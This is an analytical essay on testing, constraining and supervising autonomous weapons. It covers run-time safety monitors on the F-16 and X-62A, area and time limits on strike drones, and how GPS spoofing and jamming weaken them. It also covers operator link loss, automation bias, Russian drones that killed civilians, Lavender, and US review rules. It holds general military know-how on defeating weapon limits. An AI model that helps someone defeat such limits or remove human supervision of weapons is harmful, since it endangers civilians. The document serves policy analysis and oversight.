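One reply to Kuntz is that an army with cheap, expendable drones can find out how well they work by using them in combat. A miss loses one drone, and a few weeks of combat produce more flights than a test range could manage in years. During a long test, soldiers may die for lack of a weapon that mostly works, and the enemy may change its camouflage before the test ends. Steckler reports that expensive American systems struggled early in the war in Ukraine, and that some American firms succeeded by developing and testing on the battlefield. Airbus (2026) has signed an agreement to bring its technology into Brave1's "Test in Ukraine" programme.

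The reply is persuasive where errors mostly harm the user. Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs* describes a drone that went from prototype to combat in under a year. An operator selects an incoming attack drone, and the interceptor finds and destroys it by itself. If it misses, the defenders can try something else, and there are few civilian objects in the air for it to hit by mistake.

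A drone that searches a road for military lorries is different, because some of its errors harm people who never agreed to the test. If 1 launch in 100 hits a civilian vehicle, an army that learns this rate from 3,000 launches will already have hit about 30 civilian vehicles. It may not learn the rate at all, since a crew that has lost the video cannot report what the drone struck. The army will record its drone losses much more reliably than its mistaken strikes on civilians, so the software is likely to improve faster at hitting vehicles than at avoiding civilian ones.

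Militaries can collect much of the missing evidence without carrying out an attack. An unarmed drone can fly over the same kind of road and record which vehicles the software would have selected, and analysts can check those selections against other information. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommends adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems because the risk to human life is different, which could make such flights easier to arrange. A busy road might supply 3,000 civilian vehicles in a day, but these would amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials because they would share one place, one day's weather and one camera.

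## Safety limits placed around learned software

Testing can only estimate how often a learned system will do something dangerous. For some dangers, engineers can add a run-time monitor, a separate, simpler program that overrides the learned software when it is about to break a set limit. Engineers can then have good grounds for saying that a jet with such a monitor will stay above 5,000 feet, even if nobody can predict whether it will turn left or right.

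### Acting while recovery is still possible

A monitor relies on a backup controller, a simple program that does one thing dependably, such as levelling the wings and climbing. Many times a second, the learned software proposes an action and the monitor calculates where that action would take the aircraft. The monitor allows the action if the backup could still recover the aircraft from there, and otherwise switches control to the backup.

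By the time a vehicle reaches a limit, it is usually too late to act. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. A monitor has to keep the vehicle out of such situations, so its design must account for what the backup can do.

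Take an aircraft descending at 150 metres a second. The backup needs half a second to take effect and then produces a net upward acceleration of four times gravity (4g), or 39.2 metres per second squared. Before the aircraft levels out, it loses:

150 × 0.5 + 150² ÷ (2 × 39.2) ≈ 75 + 287 ≈ 360 metres

The monitor must therefore act at least 360 metres above the floor. The distance changes a great deal with the assumptions:

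| Descent (metres a second) | Delay (seconds) | Net upward acceleration | Height lost (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.5 | 4g | about 360 |
| 150 | 1 | 4g | about 440 |
| 150 | 0.5 | 3g | about 460 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 4g | about 1,300 |

If the designers assumed the aircraft could pull 4g, but it was heavily loaded and managed only 3g, it would drop almost 100 metres below the altitude floor. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor's guarantees no longer hold when the real vehicle differs significantly from the model they are based on.

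The calculation does not depend on the network or why it commands a dive, so engineers can bound the behaviour of software they cannot predict. They also do not have to verify the monitor again when the learned software changes, as long as the aircraft stays the same.

Airliners use the same idea without machine learning. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex main controller alongside a simpler one based on the older 747's. The simpler controller keeps the aircraft within the range of flight conditions that the older design allowed.

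The argument depends on the monitor being simple enough to check. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes training the part that decides when to switch to the backup. This might avoid some unnecessary interventions, but the monitor would then be another learned system that could fail in rare and unexpected ways. Reviewers should ask whether any part of a monitor was trained.

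### The record of automatic ground-collision avoidance

Auto GCAS, a system with hand-written rules, has protected American F-16s from flying into the ground since 2014. It compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. One g of that cancels gravity, leaving roughly the net 4g in the example above.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The jet fell at more than 270 metres a second on average. At that speed, the formula gives a height loss of about 1,100 metres.

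Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, credits the system with saving 12 jets and 13 pilots. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 jets and 12 pilots, perhaps because the two organisations updated their pages at different times. Either count is strong evidence that a monitor can work in daily service, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of jets that hit the ground with the system switched on.

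Pilots can override Auto GCAS, and would have good reason to if it often pulled up when there was no danger. Waiting until the last moment to pull up makes these false alarms rarer, but leaves less room for an error in the map or the predicted path. The US Navy will install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

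### Monitors on the X-62A

The X-62A, a modified F-16 flown in dogfights by machine-learned policies, has a "safety trip" system that dates from the late 1990s, long before the jet had AI. The system monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Chief test pilot Bill Gray told The Air Current, an aviation news site, that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve.

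Engineers did not change this system when they added AI. Gray says every test flight therefore counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an ordinary F-16. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the jet made 12 AI test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Engineers could switch between the teams' software in minutes, and one team could update its software with data from a flight and fly it again within hours.

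This is good evidence that a fixed monitor makes it safer to experiment with software that keeps changing. It is weaker evidence about uncrewed aircraft, because as of February 2026 the X-62A still flew with test pilots who could disengage the AI, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). On an uncrewed jet, software would have to complete the recovery and then decide whether to circle, continue or fly home.

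A safety trip ends the experiment each time. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler monitor that blends two commands instead of switching between them:

command sent = (1 − λ) × proposed command + λ × backup's command

The monitor repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre, a level U-turn, from the jet's present position to calculate how close the jet would come to any limit. The weight given to the backup's command, λ (lambda), is almost 0 far from the limits and rises to 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup can still recover. For example, if the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees a second towards a forbidden area and the backup commands 20 the other way, the jet rolls towards the area at 25 degrees a second when λ is 0.25 and away from it at 14 when λ is 0.9.

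The team tested this monitor on the X-62A in September 2024 with a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The jet stayed within its altitude and position limits in all 14 tests. It exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g, because its controls respond in a more complicated way than they do in the monitor's model. That model also treats the jet as a single point and leaves out wind.

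The team reports a 100 per cent success rate despite the overshoots. Counting them as successes is reasonable for a 4g limit on a jet that can turn at 9g, but a small overshoot at a national border could be serious. Even 14 perfect tests would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent, so most of the confidence in the monitor has to come from the mathematics, which depends on the model.

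A pilot trying to break the limits is a fairly good stand-in for a faulty network, since the monitor handles commands from either the same way. However, a network can change its commands far more often than a person. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flew a detailed simulation of the X-62A, and a related monitor kept the aircraft within its limits after the researchers tuned the monitor's settings.

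In April 2026 the Air Force's test pilot school evaluated "enhanced safety rules" on the X-62A, which are meant to keep autonomous aircraft inside limits set by their users. Bennet (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA*, presents this as a demonstration that the jet can follow AI commands within such limits. The Air Force account, by Kohler, confirms only that the team tested the rules. It doesn't report how often the rules intervened or whether the jet ever broke a limit. User-set limits would be more useful to a commander than fixed ones because they can change with each mission, but each change is also a chance to enter the wrong limit.

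### Limits on where, when and against what

In January 2026 a drone in Sweden searched an area, chose a target and bombed it without an operator's help. The Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the software and BAE Systems Bofors supplied the drone. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that someone pressed a button to start the mission. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest among the possible targets, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no radio link. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a pilot stood by but did not have to take over.

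People had limited that choice. Amir's headline includes the phrase "human-drawn map", and Tom's Hardware reports that the drone flew under human-set parameters to engage an armoured engineering vehicle. People therefore chose the area and the kind of target, and the software selected which object to hit. Under the Geneva understanding about naming only a class of target, the drone is an autonomous weapon system, though a more tightly limited one than a drone that can search anywhere.

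Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a strike demonstration in Karlskoga, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate test. People set the priorities before the flight, and the software scored each object it detected and pursued the highest-scoring one. If the drone lost sight of its target, it flew to the last known position and looked again. Scaleout mentions no geographic boundary, and a ranking cannot replace one. If the only object in view is a tractor that the detector has mislabelled as a radar vehicle, the tractor ranks first, so a separate rule must be able to reject every candidate.

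Such rules depend on different measurements:

| Limit | What the software has to measure | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Position | Who else is in the area |
| Time | Time since launch | What has changed since people last checked the area |
| Number of attacks | Weapons released | Whether each attack is right |
| Target type | The detector's label | Whether the label is right |

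Limits on area, time and number can hold even when the detector is badly wrong, because they depend on a position fix, a clock and a counter instead. A target-type limit usually fails along with the detector. If a network mistakes a combine harvester for a tank, a rule that allows attacks only on tanks will still permit the attack. The Harpy's target-type limit is more reliable because the weapon homes in on a radar signal, which a combine harvester does not transmit.

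An area limit can prevent many mistakes even if the detector is no better, because it can keep the weapon away from busy civilian roads. Time limits work because information about an area goes out of date. If staff have checked that an area is empty, and a civilian vehicle enters it every two hours on average, the chance that one arrives is about 4 per cent during a 320-second mission and 39 per cent during an hour-long search.

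Like an altitude floor, an area limit must account for how the aircraft moves. A jet flying at 200 metres a second and banking at 60 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of about 2.4 kilometres, so if it is heading straight for the boundary, it must start turning at least that far away. A crude rule could keep the jet 2.4 kilometres from every edge, but this would rule out 42 per cent of a 20-by-20-kilometre area. Singletary and colleagues' monitor accounts for the jet's direction, so the pilot could fly along the boundary for long periods.

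### What these limits cannot do

Instruments can measure altitude, and the laws of motion describe how it will change. Engineers can therefore write a rule such as "altitude minus floor must stay above zero" and try to prove that an aircraft will obey it. No comparable quantity shows whether a person is a civilian. Civilian status depends on who the person is and what they are doing, and wounded or surrendering soldiers are protected too. A person's category can also change while their location stays the same. A program enforcing a rule against attacking civilians would therefore need another recogniser, which would have its own error rates.

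A second recogniser can still be useful, particularly if it only has to stop an attack when an unexpected person appears. Planners can also list the coordinates of hospitals and schools as places the weapon must not attack, so that it can avoid them by location without having to recognise them. But errors in the list can leave a site unprotected. For example, a list based on the database that recorded the school in Minab as a military site would not have protected the school.

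A backup can also stop an attack only up to a certain point, because a drone can turn away while it is approaching its target but cannot recall an explosive it has dropped. The rule that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground does not work for a drone that attacks by crashing into its target, because its designers have to suspend that rule for the final dive. A monitor for such a drone therefore has to act before the last moments of the attack, at a point when the camera's view of the target may still be poor.

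Jamming weakens area limits in the same conditions that make armies want autonomy. A false satellite signal can make a drone outside the permitted area appear to be inside it. If the drone loses the satellite signal, it can estimate its position from its accelerometers, but an uncorrected error of 1 per cent of gravity would put that estimate off by about 5 kilometres after 320 seconds. Scaleout lists drift in satellite positioning among the problems its software had to handle.

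Developers can reduce this risk by comparing the camera's view with a map, or by having the monitor widen its margin as the position becomes less certain. Someone must still decide what the drone does when it can no longer determine its position. If it calls off the attack, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it carries on, the area limit no longer protects anyone. Reviewers should ask which the software does, and testers should confirm the answer by jamming the drone on a test range.

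Tight limits have drawbacks even when the navigation works. Singletary and colleagues found that their monitor began to intervene relatively far above the altitude floor, and that the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. A stronger backup would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot less control. An enemy who learns where the floor is can escape by diving below it, which would have been a sensible tactic in the AlphaDogfight Trials if the rules had allowed it.

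Developers can reduce the monitor's drawbacks by including it in training, so that the policy learns to fly effectively within the monitor's limits. However, the policy may learn to rely on the monitor to correct unsafe flying, which would be dangerous if a sensor failed. Testers should record how often the monitor intervenes, because a policy that needs correction on every flight is a poor one even if it has never broken a limit.

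## Whether a person can still supervise and intervene

Armed forces can use an automatic limit to keep a drone inside a boundary, but not to determine whether the man beside a lorry is a soldier. They usually rely on people for that. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of recognition software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a guard decides how to respond, he can look at the footage, see no weapon and do nothing. But if the software controls a weapon that attacks whatever it flags, there may be nobody who can stop the attack. Having a person in or on the loop is not enough to solve this, because that person may not understand the system, may be unable to follow every step, may be too slow or may trust the machine too much.

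### What a supervisor needs

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which can fail at any of those steps or for lack of reaction time or reach. Supervising a weapon therefore requires all five, and testers can check each one.

| Requirement | How it can be missing | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A working link | Jamming, low flight or a steep dive cuts the signal | Cut the link at different points in test flights and record what the weapon does |
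| Enough time | The attack is over before anyone can react | Send a dummy bus into the scene without warning the operator, and time how long the weapon takes to turn away |
| Relevant information | The screen shows only the machine's label or an old record | Give experienced people only what is on the screen and see whether they can tell right targets from wrong ones |
| The skill to doubt the machine | Reviewers accept every recommendation | Mix known errors into ordinary work and count how many the reviewers catch |
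| The authority to stop it | A junior operator needs permission or expects blame | Have junior operators stop attacks in exercises, and read the records of past refusals |

A drone's own manoeuvres can break its link to the operator, as enemy jamming can. Ukraine's Hornet drone communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes interrupt the connection. Many drones dive at their targets, so the link may fail just when a late order to stop would matter most.

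Designers also have to decide what a weapon does if it loses its link to the operator, for example through jamming. A weapon that needs a person's approval won't attack without the link, but one that attacks unless a person objects will go ahead, because the operator's stop command can't reach it.

The time available is easy to estimate. Suppose software flies a drone for the last 500 metres at 25 metres a second, which takes 20 seconds. The video reaches the operator half a second late, the operator needs 6 seconds to notice a problem and decide, the order takes another half-second to arrive, and the drone needs 2 seconds to turn away:

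0.5 + 6 + 0.5 + 2 = 9 seconds

An operator cannot save a bus that drives into view in the last 9 seconds before a drone hits. If six drones attack at once and the operator checks them in turn for 6 seconds each, the operator can stop only two before the others hit.

### The V2U, a drone nobody can call back

Some Russian drones appear to have no link to an operator. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the GUR, took apart a V2U attack drone in 2025 and found a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, that can run recognition software. According to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, the agency said the drone could search for and select targets by itself and "presumably" navigated by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs. But a person could also fly the version the GUR examined over the mobile phone network.

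Operators seem unable to intervene after launching later versions of the V2U drone. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, while those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. This is the firmest finding about the V2U, and it rules out supervision after launch because the drone cannot receive orders, however it picks its targets.

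How the drone picks its targets is less certain, because a drone without a link could fly to coordinates stored beforehand. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and mentions reports that the V2U runs a trained network that recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* makes the more cautious claim that the drone could find and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if its models had been trained effectively.

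CSIS also describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. It treats this as evidence that the drones chose their own targets. However, the attack came before V2Us stopped carrying modems, so an operator may have redirected them. CSIS also infers that the drones may stay together by recognising markings on one another's wings, but says it cannot confirm this.

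### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, struck a nearby building and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this drone and others of the same type, the Molniya, and found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators also found Jetson Orin computers, which Nvidia identified from photographs as its own, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The computer was not encrypted, so experts could read its stored pictures of the terrain and the code for the kinds of object the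 drone had been trained to attack.

They inferred from this that people had chosen the petrol station and that software had chosen the exact point to hit, probably a propane tank. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that the missing antenna would not prove this, since the drone could have followed a stored route. The code is much better evidence, but the public has only the Ukrainian experts' account of it. The reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, and their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Code for recognising propane tanks is also weaker evidence than a record of what the drone was aiming at when it hit the wall, because it shows only what a drone could look for.

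Other evidence makes the inference plausible. Three days before the fatal strike, Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reported a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, that drone detectors no longer gave protection in the city. These detectors pick up radio signals, and the Molniyas used there send none. But recognising a propane tank would be a new ability for a Molniya. According to CSIS, the usual version follows a moving, high-contrast object that an operator has locked on to, and does not classify it.

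Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that, if the findings hold, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of targeting. The Insider omits her condition, and Semafor's headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), makes an even stronger claim. The description that best fits the evidence is from Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame, who writes in Salon that this was a "less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting" than the V2U's because people picked the area.

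A working link might not have saved anyone, because an operator watching the last seconds would still have had to decide to call off the attack. People had sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, and local services told reporters that the targets of such attacks included fuel pumps and propane tanks. The software's failure to fly around a building may have changed who died, but the choice of target had put civilians in danger before the drone took off.

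### How readily people accept a machine's advice

Even when the link works, the person supervising may simply agree with the machine. Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion when they reject machine advice they should follow.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised that rate by 1.7 percentage points, and making the picture harder raised it by 3.5. People with a moderate knowledge of AI deferred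 to it most. Because some of the advice was right, a changed answer was not always a mistake.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares their answers with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. The cadets changed their answer after 14 per cent of recommendations and the civilians after 23 per cent. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

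On the easier pictures, where anyone could check the advice against a guide, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials. About half the advice was wrong, so they apparently accepted nearly one in five of the wrong recommendations.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason. A simpler possible explanation is that people who are good at a task defer less, whatever they know about AI. In the practice rounds the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. If so, the result would still be useful to an army, because it suggests that analysts need to keep practising identification without the machine.

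The experiment probably makes reviewers look more alert than they would be at work, because people learn to doubt advice that is wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when a machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer whose software is right 99 times out of 100 gets little practice at noticing its mistakes.

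Experience with the actual job seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did their normal kind of work. This is encouraging for experienced analysts with time to think, but less so for those who have to clear a fixed number of targets a day, because they have the same reason to hurry as the online workers.

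### What haste lets through

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Careful reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, so 20 get through. If haste lowers the share they catch to 40 per cent, 60 get through.

Reviewers also reject some recommendations that are right, and a fair judgement of their work needs both numbers:

| Reviewers | Wrong ones caught (of 100) | Right ones rejected (of 900) | Errors approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
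|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 45 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Hasty | 40 | 45 | 60 | 6.6% |
| Rejecting 40% at random | 40 | 360 | 60 | 10% |

The random reviewers catch as many errors as the hasty ones, yet the targets they approve are no more accurate than the machine's original list. Counting refusals therefore cannot show that a review works. Reviewers also tend to hurry when they have more recommendations to check. If the system now makes 5,000 recommendations with the same share of errors, the hasty reviewers approve 300 wrong ones instead of the original 20.

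The best-known account of hurried review comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and Local Call, quoted intelligence officers who had worked with Lavender, software that marked people as suspected militants. One described spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Abraham's sources also said that a sample check had found Lavender wrong about 10 per cent of the time, the same error rate as in the example above.

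The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

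These accounts are partly compatible. Commanders can accept a low level of confidence while reviewers also hurry, and a rule requiring verification does not show how long it took. A log of review times would resolve much of the disagreement, and the military could release one without identifying any target. If the officer's description is accurate, the content of the check was a bigger problem than its length. Confirming that a target is male could catch a woman marked by mistake, but it could not catch cases in which the software had picked the wrong man.

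### When a human veto makes things worse

People under stress can also overrule a machine that is right, which can be as dangerous as trusting it too much. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification.

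A veto also takes time, which matters most in defence. If a ship detects a missile 6 kilometres away, closing at 300 metres a second, the crew has 20 seconds to respond, and taking 9 seconds to confirm the target uses almost half of that. When no other aircraft are nearby, such a check would rarely prevent a mistake and could get the crew killed. The crew would use their judgement better by deciding beforehand whether airliners are in the area and switching the automatic mode on or off accordingly.

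Wood and Rebera give the best reason for keeping people involved in other attacks. Software may correctly recognise enemy soldiers as lawful targets but miss something that should make anyone hesitate to kill them. Wood and Rebera argue that people can respond to details that nobody could have written into a rule, because engineers would otherwise have included them in the software. This is persuasive for an officer who can see the scene and has time to take it in, but it hardly applies to someone approving a name and a label every 20 seconds.

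### Judging before launch

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) argues that close control during an attack is the wrong model for increasingly autonomous machines. It compares such control to micromanagement and argues for mission command instead, in which a commander states an operation's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out the rest. Armies have relied on human subordinates in this way for well over a century.

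The comparison works only in part. A lieutenant ordered to destroy a depot who finds a school there can infer that the commander would not want the attack. A drone that has learned to recognise depots does not understand the purpose of the order and will attack if the building looks like a depot. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. A commander who relies on decisions made before launch therefore has to foresee the exceptions that a good lieutenant would notice on the spot.

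Relying on a person's earlier judgment is feasible when that person has identified the particular object, little time will pass and few civilians could come near it. McAuliffe describes a Ukrainian drone that lost contact with its operator in November 2025, then hit what was probably a Russian tank that the operator had already selected. The operator could no longer stop the attack, but he had judged that object in that place shortly before.

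People have much less control when they name an area or a type of target and the weapon searches for a long time. At an assumed 25 metres a second, a V2U takes about 27 minutes to fly 40 kilometres, and whoever launched it cannot know what will be in front of its camera when it arrives. The people who launched the drone in Zaporizhzhia could be sure that the petrol station would still be there, but they could not know who would be standing beside it.

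Official positions differ on whether a person must verify each target. McAuliffe reports that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence requires people to verify targets in the final stages. Russia does not insist on verification of each target and instead emphasises being able to alter or deactivate a weapon or limit what it attacks. If a V2U has no receiver, nobody can deactivate it in flight, so only the limits set before launch remain. Ukraine's practice may not match its rule either. Its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used a drone in Crimea that chose its own targets without a radio link, but had not mass-produced it.

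Testers can measure the difference by recording, for every trial, the time between a person's last look at the target and the impact. For a drone following a tank that its pilot has just selected, this time is a few seconds. For a drone sent to search a distant road, it is at least the length of the flight, and it may be days if the staff who planned the mission worked from old photographs.

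## Deciding whether to field, restrict or refuse a system

Even if a weapon tests well, someone must still decide whether an army should use it, including which errors are acceptable, in which places, and who is responsible for them. One formal step is a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own rules require a legal review.

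### What a legal review needs to know

A reviewer checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers, and whether the weapon causes needless suffering. For a weapon that picks its own targets, it is harder to establish whether its users can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. Passing the review does not make every later attack lawful. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions in every attack.

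When a weapon uses a learned detector to make part of the distinction between military targets and civilians, the detector's error rates become evidence in the weapon's legal review. A soldier with a rifle makes that distinction himself, so the reviewer mainly needs to know that the rifle shoots where he aims. The share of a detector's alerts that are wrong depends on how much civilian traffic is present, so a reviewer could reasonably approve the same detector for a front with few civilian cars and reject it for a busy road. A useful approval therefore specifies the places, target types and flight times it covers, and the version of the network that the testers examined.

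### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve every attack. Liang notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

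At the Pentagon, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times, joined by the head of research before development and the head of acquisition before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

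| Step | What officials need to see | Why a learned system strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | That users can direct the weapon at lawful targets in its expected use | Error rates differ from place to place |
| Testing | That it works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and stays within the intended time and area | The enemy can create conditions that no tester tried |
| Human judgement | Clear controls, and technology and data that staff can audit and explain | Nobody can read a rule out of the network, and the supplier may not know all its training data |
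| Senior review | Whether the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved | Two networks with the same average score can make different mistakes |

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says that changes due to machine learning require new testing, but only a substantial difference that takes the weapon outside its earlier approval triggers a new senior review. This distinction matters most for software that engineers retrain often. A developer who retrains a detector every week produces 52 versions a year, and three senior officials will not examine all of them. The officials could agree in advance on what counts as substantial, such as any new error on a fixed set of ambulance pictures.

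The US directive exempts some weapons from senior review. One exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, as long as they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously. The Geneva understanding is based on what a weapon can do, rather than how it is intended to function, so a drone capable of selecting a tank to attack might count as autonomous in Geneva and still skip senior review in Washington. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of an agreed definition as a critical gap. Under the directive, officials must document each exemption before development and again before fielding, so a legislator can ask for that document.

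The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. It therefore appears not to cover software such as Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire on them, even though the school in Minab was added to the target list through Maven.

### What changed in 2026

On 5 June President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. Anyone relying on the 2023 text should check whether a newer one has replaced it. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), speeds up the adoption of AI but requires it to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. This standard is hard to meet, as the landmine detectors showed when they were used in a new country.

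Michael Horowitz, who helped write the previous administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that the order contains "a lot more continuity" than change. Senator Ruben Gallego worried about the haste. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his argument that a friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident could lead to American forces losing access to foreign bases and airspace. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. His argument should matter even to officials who care only about military advantage.

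The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, reports that the doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate actions now. The doctrine also includes a warning against over-reliance on AI and keeps commanders responsible. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing the present, so the reply is compatible with the doctrine's description of a possible future.

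Congress may write some of these safeguards into law. A Senate committee's draft would make the senior review a legal requirement and specify what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses, which would help with the shortage of published failure data. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang judged in the summer that it was uncertain whether the Senate text would finally pass. The Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the testing office that the Senate draft relies on.

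Rules also work only if people follow them. In October, Congress's audit office reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects admitted that their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. But other projects probably have the same problem, because the division that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

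### The cost of delay

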